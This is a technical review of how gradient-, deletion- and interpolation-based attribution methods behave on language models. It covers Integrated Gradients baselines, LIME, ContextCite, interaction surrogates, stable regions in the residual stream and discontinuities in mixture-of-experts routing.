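Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, found that six open models give meaningful answers when they receive a vector that belongs to no token. They asked questions such as "Are apples red?" and moved the noun's embedding in a straight line from "apples" to "bananas". Llama 3's answer changed gradually from yes to no. When they asked whether the mixture was a fruit, the answer was yes throughout. When they asked the models to repeat the word, the only likely answers were tokens related to apples and bananas, so the midpoint does not represent some third word.

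Marro and colleagues got similar results when they changed how long a token lasts. A transformer combines information from different positions through attention, which is a weighted sum over tokens. They multiplied each token's weight by a duration, normally 1, and adjusted the positions to match. They gave Llama 3 a sentence that repeats "apple" four times, asked how many fruits it mentions, and reduced the durations of the four words together. The most likely answer changed from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. Over 200 counting prompts, the six models gave on average 2.9 times as many different answers as they would have if duration made no difference.

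These experiments are good evidence that some off-vocabulary inputs are meaningful, but much weaker evidence for gradient-based attribution. The smoothness that Nikolaou and colleagues proved already guarantees gradual transitions along any path. It is more surprising that the answers stay sensible, but neither fact implies that the gradient at "apples" predicts the output at "bananas".

Marro and colleagues also measured how the probability of an answer changes between two inputs. They took 50 pairs of objects, asked four yes-or-no questions about each pair, and moved from one object to the other in 40 steps. They divided the steepest slope of the answer's probability by the probability's range, so a straight line over a path of length 1 would give 1. The average was 6.2, with models ranging from 5.0 for Llama 3 to 9.3 for Phi 3. In about 21 percent of cases, the probability of "yes" or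 "no" went at least 0.05 outside the range between its values at the two real words.

The steep logistic curve from the first section, whose gradient badly mispredicted large steps, would score 12.5 on the same measure. The measured curves may not be logistic, and the ratio can also be high when both words give nearly the same answer, which makes the range tiny. Still, an average of 6.2 would be unlikely if the response were close to linear.

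These measurements concern probabilities, while many attribution methods explain logits, which could be much closer to linear. When asked for the most common color of the mixture, Llama 3 and several other models answered "green" near the middle of the path, although the answers at the two ends were red and yellow. Logits that change linearly along the path can produce this result. Suppose that the logit of "red" falls from 10 to 0, that of "yellow" rises from 0 to 10, and that of "green" stays at 6. At the midpoint, red and yellow are both at 5, so green leads. The gradient of each logit would then exactly predict how that logit changes when one word is swapped for the other. Even if a model behaves smoothly between words, testing how well gradients work on text requires comparing their estimates with the model's output on actual edited prompts.

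### Integrated Gradients from an empty prompt

Adding up gradients along the line from "apples" to "bananas" would give the full effect of the swap. But running the model once on the new prompt gives the same number, so the sum is useful only for dividing a change among several tokens. Integrated Gradients usually divides a change among all the tokens in the prompt. The standard baseline sets every embedding to zero, and the path from there to the prompt multiplies all the embeddings by α, which rises from 0 to 1.

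Every word fades at once along this path, unlike the path between two fruits, where only one noun changes. Liu and colleagues examined the gradients along the path for a prompt in which Llama 3.2 predicts that a person is "liberal". The plain gradient at the real prompt ranks "Columbia" as the most influential word, but Integrated Gradients gives disproportionately large scores to the earliest words.

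The gradients near the start of the path cause this, because they are very large and dominate the total. At α of about 0.01, the prompt is almost indistinguishable from an empty one, and influence falls off roughly exponentially from the first position onward. Liu and colleagues attribute this falloff to attention sinks, initial tokens that transformers attend to strongly regardless of content. In the middle of the path, function words such as "and" often score highest. The gradients resemble those at the real prompt only near α = 1.

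Normalization in transformers probably contributes to the size of these gradients. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models divide each vector by the root mean square of its entries before processing it. A perpendicular step of a given length turns a short vector more than a long one, so shrinking an embedding by a factor of ten makes the normalized vector about ten times as sensitive to such steps. This growth stops when the vector is so small that the divisor is mostly the constant the models add to avoid dividing by zero.

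A completeness check can't detect this problem, because an exact integral still adds up to the difference between the model's outputs on the real and empty prompts, even if most of the attribution comes from a region that no text ever reaches. On the Ames housing data, by contrast, the numerical attributions didn't add up to the correct total. Liu and colleagues also score each token by the length of its attribution vector, which doesn't preserve completeness even when the integral is exact. For example, two coordinates with attributions of 3 and −3 contribute nothing to the sum, but the vector has a length of about 4.2.

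They show the distorted path for only one prompt, which doesn't establish how common the problem is. Their larger benchmark, described below, provides broader but less direct evidence.

### Paths and baselines made of real tokens

Discretized Integrated Gradients, an early fix published by Sanyal and Ren in 2021, replaces the straight path with a bent one whose intermediate points lie at or near the embeddings of real words. Liu and colleagues describe it as an adaptation of path integration to the discrete embedding space of language models. The gradients are then computed at points that are more like the inputs the model was trained on.

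Restricting the path to real words has two limits. First, the vocabulary is finite, so an analyst can't make the steps arbitrarily small, and each step is a first-order estimate of a word swap, which introduces error. Stopping near real words instead allows smaller steps but makes the inputs less realistic. Second, a sequence of real words may not form a sensible sentence. If each word in a question moves separately through its neighbors in embedding space, the intermediate prompts may be as unlike the model's training data as a faded prompt.

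Another approach is to train the model on text with missing tokens. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do this with the 8-billion-parameter model Steerling-8B in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. During training, they draw a noise level between 0 and 1 and replace each token with a mask token with that probability. The model learns to reconstruct the hidden tokens. The input is nearly complete text at low noise levels and only masks at level 1. The model therefore learns that a mask means "no information at this position", and an analyst can use masks as an in-distribution baseline.

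A trained mask token is a better baseline than a zero vector for comparing a prompt with and without some of its words, because the model was trained on texts with every proportion of tokens masked. It helps less with gradients, because the straight line from the mask's embedding to a word's embedding still passes through vectors that represent neither, and the model was trained only on the endpoints. This approach also requires training a new model, which took about 1.35 trillion tokens of text for Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

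An ordinary language model can do something similar without a mask, at a price. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define the score of a prompt token as

$$A=\log\frac{P(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt with that token unknown})}$$

The denominator is the average probability of the response when each token in the vocabulary is placed in that position. The average is weighted by the model's own probability for each token given the rest of the prompt, which follows from Bayes' rule. Each evaluation uses real tokens, and implausible substitutes get little weight. But calculating the average directly requires one evaluation per vocabulary entry for each position.

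The score is also easy to misinterpret because it depends on how well the surrounding words predict the token. Suppose that a response has probability 0.9 with the actual token and 0.01 with any other. If the surrounding words give the actual token a probability of only 0.02, the denominator is about 0.028 and the score is 3.5. If they give it a probability of 0.95, the denominator is 0.86 and the score is 0.05, even though the model responds to a change of token in exactly the same way. The score therefore measures how much new information the token adds to the rest of the prompt.

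### Two faithfulness tests

Researchers usually compare token attributions by removing the tokens that a method ranks highest. If the ranking is good, the probability of the original answer should drop sharply. Liu and colleagues applied this test to six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models supplied the last word of a story or completed an English translation from German, with 1,000 passages for each task. Liu and colleagues removed the top 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens and combined the drops in log-probability into one score, where more negative is better.

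The first test replaced each removed embedding with zeros, and Integrated Gradients with 20 points was the best method in one of the twelve combinations of model and task. The second test instead used a padding token, a filler normally added to make texts the same length. Integrated Gradients then won none of the twelve outright and tied for best in one. The paper's own method, Fisher Scope (last column of the table), scores each token by how strongly it affects the model's whole distribution over next tokens.

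| Model and task | Replacement | Random | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, story | Zeros | −0.23 | −1.12 | −0.69 | −1.17 |
| | Padding | −0.34 | −1.32 | −0.77 | −1.37 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, story | Zeros | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.41 |
| | Padding | −0.54 | −1.81 | −1.80 | −1.86 |
| Gemma 3 1B, story | Zeros | −0.42 | −1.56 | −0.69 | −1.67 |
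| | Padding | −0.63 | −0.80 | −0.81 | −0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B, translation | Zeros | −0.18 | −1.17 | −1.34 | −1.20 |
| | Padding | −0.14 | −0.43 | −0.42 | −0.46 |

On the Qwen models, Integrated Gradients matched gradient times input almost exactly but required 20 times as many gradient evaluations. It did much worse on Llama 3.2 3B. The Gemma results depend mostly on what replaces the removed tokens. On the 1B model, Integrated Gradients appears less than half as good as Fisher Scope when the replacement is zeros, but the two methods are indistinguishable when it is padding. Integrated Gradients' only clear win, on translation with the 4B model, also disappears when the replacement changes. Both versions of the test use the same token rankings, so these differences come entirely from the replacement.

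Neither Fisher Scope nor Temperature Scope uses the correct next token, yet at least one of them significantly beat the best standard method in 10 of 12 combinations. Liu and colleagues conclude that likely predictions depend on the same tokens that move the whole distribution. But if zeroing a token disrupts the whole computation, it will lower the probability of almost any confident answer. The test may therefore favor methods that find fragile positions as much as methods that find the evidence for a particular answer.

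A second comparison is more favorable to Integrated Gradients. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested attributions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in three tasks: completing facts, answering questions from a paragraph, and judging the sentiment of film reviews. It measured how much of the answer's probability remains after zeroing the highest-ranked tokens, and how much remains after zeroing all the others. The total score is the second quantity minus the first, each averaged over different numbers of tokens, so higher is better.

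| Method | Facts | Questions | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The plain gradient did worse than a random ranking on two of the three tasks. Integrated Gradients scored more than twice as high as gradient times input on questions, which conflicts with the results on the smaller Llama models. One likely reason is that Jantsch and colleagues removed tokens only from the supporting paragraph or the review. If the distortion from the faded path falls mainly on the first tokens of the prompt, this design could hide much of it. The models, tasks and scoring also differ, so the two comparisons don't settle how good Integrated Gradients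 is in general. Averaging the attention weights, which uses no gradient, beat Integrated Gradients on every task.

The winning method passes the target token's direction backward through the network, but for some units it replaces the derivative with the unit's output divided by its input. This ratio is the slope of a straight line from zero to the current value. For SiLU, the smooth activation function in these models, an input of about −1.28 gives an output of −0.28 and a derivative of 0, so an ordinary gradient passes nothing back, but the ratio is 0.22. Like a forward difference, the ratio measures change over a larger distance, which corrects for the uninformative local slope at this point.

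Jantsch and colleagues warn that their linear approximations may fail where components interact strongly, and acknowledge that zeroing tokens can create out-of-distribution inputs. Their numbers, like those in the previous table, measure how well each method predicts the effect of this kind of damage to the input, not the effect of rewriting a sentence.

### Deleting words with LIME

Deleting words and watching the output may be more natural than using a zero vector, which a reader can't type. LIME for text deletes words and fits a linear surrogate to the results. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes the default procedure for a text with d distinct words.

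1. LIME draws a number s between 1 and d, with every value equally likely, and picks s words at random.
2. It deletes every occurrence of those words and runs the model on what is left. It repeats this 5,000 times.
3. It gives each altered text a weight that depends only on the share of words deleted.
4. It fits a weighted linear model that predicts the output from the presence or absence of each word.

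This version has no bins, so it avoids the artifacts seen on the loan rule. If the model returns 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's coefficients approach 1 for that word and 0 for all others. A discontinuous rule about a single word causes no trouble because the word is either present or absent, and a straight line can pass through any two points.

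The difficulty starts with rules that combine words. Suppose a filter flags a message if it contains both "urgent" and "password". For a long message and a very wide kernel, the formula that Mardaoui and Garreau derive gives each word in a rule that needs p words together a coefficient of

$$\beta=\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

When the model's answer depends on a single word, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1. With two such words, each gets 0.5, and with three, each gets 0.3. All the other words get coefficients close to zero, so LIME finds the right words, which Mardaoui and Garreau rightly call a satisfying property.

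But LIME's coefficients don't show how the words combine. A filter that flags messages containing either word gets the same coefficients as the one that requires both. The either-word filter's output equals the sum of the two one-word rules minus the "both" rule, and LIME's coefficients are linear in the model, so each word gets 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The two surrogates differ only in their constant term, which a chart of word scores leaves out.

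| Words still present | "Both" rule | Surrogate | "Either" rule | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 1.17 |
| One | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |

Deleting only "urgent" from a flagged message clears it under the "both" rule but has no effect under the "either" rule, yet the surrogate predicts a drop of 0.5 in both cases. The surrogate explains 75 percent of the variance over LIME's own samples for each rule, so a reasonably good fit does not rule out this error. At the default kernel width, the coefficients do differ in a long text, at about 0.63 for "both" and 0.37 for "either". But the user would have to know these reference values to tell the rules apart, and the surrogate still predicts 0.29 for a message missing one of the two words under the "both" rule.

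Mardaoui and Garreau tested a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME's output over 100 runs closely matched their theory, which gives coefficients of 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two words when the kernel is wide and the review is long. Yet in a review with all three words, deleting any one word leaves the output at 1, because the remaining words still satisfy one half of the rule. The coefficients are averages over many random deletions, and none of them equals the effect of a specific edit to the actual review.

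LIME's neighborhood is very wide. LIME deletes about half the distinct words on average, and a text missing half of them still gets 50 percent of the weight of an intact text. For a text with 30 distinct words, only about 167 of the 5,000 samples lack exactly one word. As with tabular LIME, the kernel width can also reverse a coefficient's sign. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a kernel width of 0.1 and a positive one at widths above 0.2, including the default of 0.25.

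These incomplete texts were less of a problem for the classifiers that Mardaoui and Garreau studied, which take word frequencies as input and ignore word order. A language model depends on word order, and a message missing every second word is unlike most of its training data. Its response may reflect the broken grammar rather than the loss of a particular fact. LIME also never adds words, so it can't show that an answer depends on the absence of "not".

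### Deleting sentences with ContextCite

Deletion is less destructive when the units are larger, since removing one sentence from a document leaves the others grammatical. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes sentences to find the parts of a supplied text that support a model's answer. It removes random subsets, computes the probability of the original answer each time, and fits a linear surrogate to the results. A penalty sets most of the surrogate's coefficients to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter, so the method can work with a few dozen runs of the model.

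ContextCite fits the log-odds of the answer instead of its probability, which helps when sentences contribute separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the log-odds are −4 with neither of two sentences, and each sentence adds 4. The probabilities are then 0.02 with no sentence, 0.5 with one and 0.98 with both. A linear surrogate fits the log-odds exactly, so it correctly predicts deletions that weren't used to fit it. The surrogate doesn't use the slope at the original document, so curvature in the embedding space doesn't matter as long as the effects of the sentences add up.

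Changing the scale can't repair a rule that requires several sentences together, because any rescaling of a two-valued output still has two values. Let the answer depend on k sentences that must all be present, and let each deletion keep every sentence with probability one half. The best linear surrogate then explains a share of the variance equal to

$$R^2=\frac{k}{2^k-1}$$

This share is 67 percent for two sentences, 43 percent for three, and only 16 percent for five. These shares cover all possible deletions, so they also describe how well the surrogate predicts the effect of new deletions.

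The ContextCite paper reports the rank correlation between predicted and real effects on deletions not used for fitting. This checks the surrogate much more directly than inspecting the highest-ranked sentences does. But a surrogate with a high rank correlation can still be wrong about the size of an effect. For the rule with two sentences, the correlation is 0.82, although the surrogate predicts only half the real effect of removing one sentence from the full document. If either sentence is sufficient alone, as when a document states the same fact twice, the correlation is again 0.82, but the surrogate predicts an effect from that removal when the real effect is zero.

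Long answers are also harder to attribute because a model generates them one token at a time, and each token can depend on the earlier ones as well as on the prompt. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that methods relating each generated token directly to the prompt miss any influence that passes through earlier parts of the answer. Suppose a model copies a number from sentence 1 of the prompt into its reasoning, then computes a result that depends 80 percent on the copied number and 20 percent on sentence 2. Direct attribution for the result gives sentence 2 a score of 0.2 and sentence 1 a score of 0.

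Their method, CAGE, builds a graph of such influences and follows them back to the prompt. It sets negative scores to zero, rescales the influences on each generated token so that they sum to 1, and stores them in a matrix A. The total influence is

$$Y=A(I-A)^{-1}=A+A^2+A^3+\dots$$

where I is the identity matrix and the powers of A count influences that pass through one, two or more intermediate tokens. In the example, sentence 1 now gets 0.8 and sentence 2 keeps its 0.2. Walker and Ewetz tested the method on four Llama and Qwen models, with tasks that require several steps of reasoning, and report average improvements of up to 40 percent over direct attribution. The graph inherits any errors in the scores it starts from, however. It also assumes that influence multiplies along a chain, and Walker and Ewetz describe this as a linear abstraction that doesn't try to reproduce the transformer's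 full nonlinearity. Discarding negative scores means that a sentence which argued against the answer disappears from the explanation.

### Surrogates with interaction terms

A surrogate can represent combinations of sentences if it includes terms for them. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ each be 1 when the corresponding sentence is present and 0 when it is absent. A rule that requires both sentences is exactly $z_1z_2$, and a rule that requires at least one is exactly $z_1+z_2-z_1z_2$. In both cases, adding the $z_1z_2$ term raises the share of variance explained from 67 to 100 percent. The term's coefficient is positive when the sentences work only together and negative when they are redundant.

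The problem is finding the right terms. A document with 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, so testing each one is out of the question. SPEX, a method published in 2025, relies on the assumption that only a few combinations matter. It first rewrites the model's response to deletions as a sum of wave-like terms, one for each subset of units. With $s=2z-1$, so that a present unit counts as 1 and an absent one as −1, the rule for two sentences becomes

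$$z_1z_2=\tfrac14\,(1+s_1+s_2+s_1s_2)$$

All the other terms are zero, however many units the document has. SPEX deletes units in a pattern that lets it find the few large terms with techniques from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a limited number of noisy measurements. On long inputs, it reconstructed language models' outputs up to 20 percent more faithfully than methods that give one score per unit.

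SPEX can require tens of thousands of runs of the model, and its successor, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many. ProxySPEX fits boosted trees, which gradient-based methods cannot explain, to the model's outputs on masked inputs and then reads the important interactions from the trees. This works because large interactions in language models tend to appear alongside smaller ones drawn from the same units, and a tree that splits on one unit after another easily finds these nested interactions.

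These results are good evidence that surrogates can work on discrete inputs. Each part of the input is either present or absent, so there are no intermediate values for a fit to misrepresent, and the surrogate's predictions can be tested on unseen deletions without relying on a choice of axioms. The gain of up to 20 percent suggests that interactions matter to how language models use long texts, though a relative improvement doesn't measure how much of the response remains unexplained.

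This accuracy covers only the edits that the surrogate can represent. Its variables record whether each sentence is present, so it can't predict the effect of rewriting one. If a contract says that payment is due in 30 days, a perfect deletion surrogate can show that the model's answer depends on that clause. Finding out what the model would answer if the clause said 60 days still requires changing the number and running the model.

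## Moving between two prompts inside a language model

Running a model on a contract that says 30 days, and again on one that says 60, shows the output for each contract but not how the output changes between them. Marro and colleagues studied the points in between by mixing two word embeddings at the model's input. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studies them one layer further in, using the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer of a transformer adds its output.

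### Flat stretches with a jump between them

The clearest experiment uses two prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". Let A and B be the vectors at the last token after the first layer. Janiak and colleagues replace A with a point on the straight line from A to B, run the remaining layers, and record F, the vector that leaves the last layer at that position. (This is a form of activation patching, which means replacing an internal activation with its value from another run.) They repeat this for 50 evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1 and measure how far the output has moved:

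$$d(\alpha)=\lVert F(A)-F(A+\alpha(B-A))\rVert$$

Dividing by d(1) gives a curve from 0 to 1. The prompts differ only in the last word, and a token can't influence earlier positions, so both ends of the path match ordinary runs on real text, and only the points in between are artificial.

In Qwen2-0.5B, the curves for three dissimilar pairs stay nearly flat, rise sharply, and flatten again. The difference between the logits of the top two predictions ("quiet" and "a" for the house) changes in a similar way, so the jump also appears in the model's predictions. For three similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curves are close to straight lines. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream divides into stable regions where the output barely changes. They also conclude that dissimilar prompts fall in different regions, while similar prompts probably share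 one.

The evidence for the jump is stronger than the evidence that the regions correspond to meaning. Any smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough distance, and dividing by d(1) hides how short the distance was. A larger check in the same paper has a similar weakness. Pairs whose steepest slope was below 1.2 always shared their last token, while pairs with a slope above 10 had different last tokens. But the low-slope pairs were often unrelated passages that both ended in "the" or "and". After a single layer, the vector at the last position probably still mostly represents that token, so A and B would be close whatever the passages were about.

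The jumps get sharper with model size and with training. Janiak and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books and found steeper median curves in larger models of two families, OLMo and Qwen2, up to 7 billion parameters. Randomly initialized models give almost straight lines, and the curves steepen during training. This steepening levels off earlier in the smaller OLMo model than in the larger one. In these pairs the earlier words differ too, so placing B in the first prompt creates a mixture that matches no real text, even at α = 1.

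They also compared stable regions with linear regions, the pieces within which a ReLU network is exactly linear. Qwen2 uses smooth units, so they counted how many gates in the last layer changed sign between the two ends of the path. Typically hundreds or thousands did, even though the output seemed to cross only one boundary. A single unit switching on is therefore unlikely to have caused the jump.

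Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma". Later work that used rotations instead of straight lines found stable regions in Gemma-2-9B. The exception may therefore depend on the version of Gemma or on the method.

### How the layers build a boundary

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the source of the jump in GPT-2 Large. They recorded the path after each layer and found that every layer flattens the stable regions a little and sharpens the boundary. They then froze parts of the network at their average output along the path. Freezing the MLP blocks, which process each position separately, removed the stable regions completely, while freezing the attention blocks made little difference.

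They also measured the Jacobian of each MLP block, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. Its overall size spikes at the boundary. A modest difference per layer is enough to produce a steep boundary, because the stretching multiplies from layer to layer. If each of 30 layers stretched distances near the boundary by 10 percent more than elsewhere, the boundary would end up about 17 times as steep.

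### How far a stable region extends

The distance to the boundary depends on the direction in which the activation moves. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) measures this distance with rotations, which keep the vector's length fixed. It rotates an early activation toward a chosen direction. The stable region ends at the angle where the change in a late layer first exceeds a threshold, and the paper takes the median of this angle over 30 short prompts.

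Their question was whether the model treats some directions as special. Theories of how a network could compute with more features than it has dimensions predict that it must suppress small accidental mixtures of features while still responding to each feature itself. A mixture of two feature directions should then need a larger push than either one alone. For a mixture with shares cos φ and sin φ of two perpendicular directions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fit

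$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p=1$$

where α is the angle at which the region ends for the mixture, and α₁ and α₂ are the angles for the pure directions. If p = 2, mixing makes no difference. If p is above 2, the pure directions are privileged. For two equally sensitive directions in equal shares, the formula gives $\sin\alpha = 2^{1/2-1/p}\sin\alpha_1$, which the last column of the table expresses as the extra push that the mixture needs.

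| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Median p | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (average difference between matched prompts, such as "he" and "she") | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| From a sparse autoencoder, which learns directions that are rarely active | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO, found by searching for large effects downstream | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Differences between randomly paired prompts | 2.02 | 0.3% |
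| Main directions of variation (PCA) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The strictest control uses differences between randomly paired prompts, which differ from contrastive directions only in lacking a shared concept. The contrastive result held in six models, at several layers and with other measures of the output. Contrastive directions stand out only slightly, though, and one reason may be that they only approximate the features a model uses. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and fell toward 2 as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated away from them.

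If the late layer responded linearly to a push, its squared displacement would be a quadratic form, which corresponds to an exponent of p = 2. An exponent above 2 is therefore a sign of behavior that no single table of derivatives can describe. The cause is less certain, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim allow that stable regions may reflect general robustness the model learned rather than the correction of errors in particular features.

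### Regions for refusal and for languages

The points between two activations are artificial, so the boundary might be an artifact that would appear between any two vectors. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) tests this by measuring speed along a circle through two activations. Speed is the length of the derivative of the output with respect to the angle. Between two natural activations, taken from real text, the speed is low near each one and rises to a barrier in between. Synthetic activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones, generally have no barrier between them, and both lie in the same low-speed region.

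In three models, a random natural pair had a higher barrier than a random synthetic pair 94 to 99.6 percent of the time. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) had already found that their synthetic activations lacked the stable regions that surround real ones. The boundaries are therefore specific to the activations that real text produces, and an analyst who studies artificial activations may miss them.

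Finlayson and colleagues then looked along directions with a known meaning. For refusal, they used the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Maps of Llama 3 8B Instruct along this direction often show two low-speed regions, which they call basins, with activations from refusals in one and those from compliant answers in the other. In one test, they asked the model "Why is the sky blue?" and moved only the activation at the first position of its answer into the refusal region. The model refused, and the activations for later tokens fell in the refusal region without further intervention. This test on a single request doesn't show how often the method works.

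English, Chinese and Greek activations also fall in three separate regions, and the English region is by far the largest. In a larger test, Finlayson and colleagues pushed activations from English text toward Chinese, choosing the size of each push to end at the point of lowest speed in the neighboring region. On 10,000 tokens of web text, 6.6 percent of the model's top predictions were still not Chinese, compared with 8.2 percent for the best fixed push size. On Wikipedia, the figures were 10.6 and 11.2 percent. The gains are modest, but the location of a region does help predict what the model will write.

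### What a gradient can miss

None of these studies tested an attribution method, so the consequence for explanation is an inference, though the curves of Janiak and colleagues make it a fairly direct one. The slope of the relative distance at α = 0 equals the length of the first-order estimate of the output's change divided by the length of the real change. If the relative distance grows by 0.002 over the first of the 49 steps between the 50 points, the slope is about 0.1, so the estimate made at A is about a tenth as long as the real change from A to B. An estimate made at a boundary where the slope is 10 would be ten times as long as the real change. For a similar pair with a slope near 1 throughout, the estimate would be about the right length.

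Inside a stable region, the gradient can therefore be small even though a finite move changes the answer, as on the flat part of the steep logistic curve. The speeds and Jacobians support this, because they are measured derivatives and are low where natural activations lie. But they describe whole vectors, while an attribution usually concerns one logit, which could change even when the rest of the vector hardly moves.

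A small gradient can still be useful for ranking components. If a stable region shrinks all their slopes by about the same factor, the ranking is correct even though the sizes are wrong. But the shrinkage could plausibly be uneven, because the region ends at different angles in different directions, and that would distort the ranking too.

Adding up gradients from A to B recovers the full change, but it relies on points that real prompts may never reach, as does Integrated Gradients from an empty prompt.

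### Choosing one token

In all these experiments, a language model's probabilities change continuously, but its text can only change by whole tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token. Suppose two tokens share all the probability and their logits differ by 0.01, so their probabilities are 50.25 and 49.75 percent. Changing the difference to −0.01 moves each probability by only half a percentage point, but it changes which token is picked. Every later token may then change too.

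As with the alarm in the first section, explaining the underlying score (here, the difference between the two logits) avoids a zero gradient at that position but does little to explain the rest of the answer. The jump comes from the decoding rule, not the network. If the program instead samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the probability of a whole answer is a product of smooth functions, so it changes smoothly with the input embeddings.

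Finding the tokens that affect a model's answer requires finite changes. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) starts from a model's greedy answer, substitutes another token at one position, and lets the model continue several times to see how the outcome changes. Earlier methods selected positions where the model's next-token distribution was spread out. They often flagged harmless choices, such as between "company" and "company's", because a model can be uncertain about a word that doesn't affect the outcome.

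*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses the model's confidence to choose branching points. On a set of competition mathematics problems, 83 percent of these points fell in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one, often at a variable, digit or operator. This result shows where the method branches, and is weaker evidence of where an answer switches.

A token can match the outcome perfectly without having caused it. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which can fill in the positions of a text in any order. Its theory assumes "fork tokens" whose value and the final answer nearly determine each other. If the model fills in the most confident positions first, those tokens can determine the fork token's value before the model fills it in. The fork token would then look decisive in the finished text, even though the tokens filled in before it had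 already determined the outcome.

### Sending a token to a few experts

Some language models also jump inside the network. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The design saves computation and is common in recent large models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each of 48 layers and uses 8 per token in each layer. The router gives expert i a score $z_i(x)$, keeps the set S of the k highest scores, and combines those experts' outputs $E_i(x)$:

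$$f(x)=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{z_j(x)}}\,E_i(x)$$

While S stays the same, this function is as smooth as its experts. When the scores of a chosen expert and an unchosen one cross, the unchosen expert replaces the chosen one. Their scores are equal at the crossing, so both would have the same weight w, and the layer's output jumps by w times the difference between their outputs. With k = 2 and scores of 2, 1 and 1, the weight is 0.27, so the jump is 27 percent of that difference. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof of smoothness doesn't extend to a model with such a router.

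In *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) checked this in a four-layer image classifier with 32 experts and k = 4. The difference in output remained as they shrank the step across a boundary toward zero, whereas it would have vanished if the function were steep but continuous. They had picked an input with a large jump, so the experiment shows that jumps exist but not how large they usually are.

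Large language models cross these boundaries often. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same texts with two software systems, one for generating text and one for training (*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*). The two systems should compute the same function, but they round numbers differently. About 10 percent of the routers' choices differed, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. *Variational Routing* (2026) also found that very small noise changes which experts a router selects, especially in the first two layers.

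Most of these switches have little effect. Ma and colleagues measured the difference between the two systems' token probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.0015 for the mixture-of-experts model and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, which has no router. When they forced the training system to reuse the recorded expert choices, the mixture-of-experts model's divergence fell to 0.00075, so routing accounted for almost 90 percent of its excess over Qwen3-8B. A few changes were much larger than the average. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the model with a router, and reusing the choices removed most of that gap too.

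More experts need not make the outputs less stable. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, trained small language models with 8 to 64 experts and compared runs that differed only in how the work was divided among processors. As the number of experts grew, the share of near-ties, in which the last chosen expert scores barely higher than the first unchosen one, rose from 2.7 to 23.3 percent, but the final models' predictions did not drift further apart. However, the study compared whole training runs, in which an early rounding difference has time to spread through all the weights, so it didn't measure how much switching one expert for another changes a finished model's output.

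*Output Dilution* (2026) gives stronger evidence that switches can be harmless. It adds noise to parts of a mixture-of-experts model and tests whether probes, small classifiers trained on the layer's clean output, still work. The router was the most robust part. In 8 of 16 layers, the probes never reached the paper's threshold for fragility, even with noise of size 10 on router scores that typically vary by about 0.5. Noise that large must make the choice of experts nearly random. However, a probe can keep working even when the model's next token changes.

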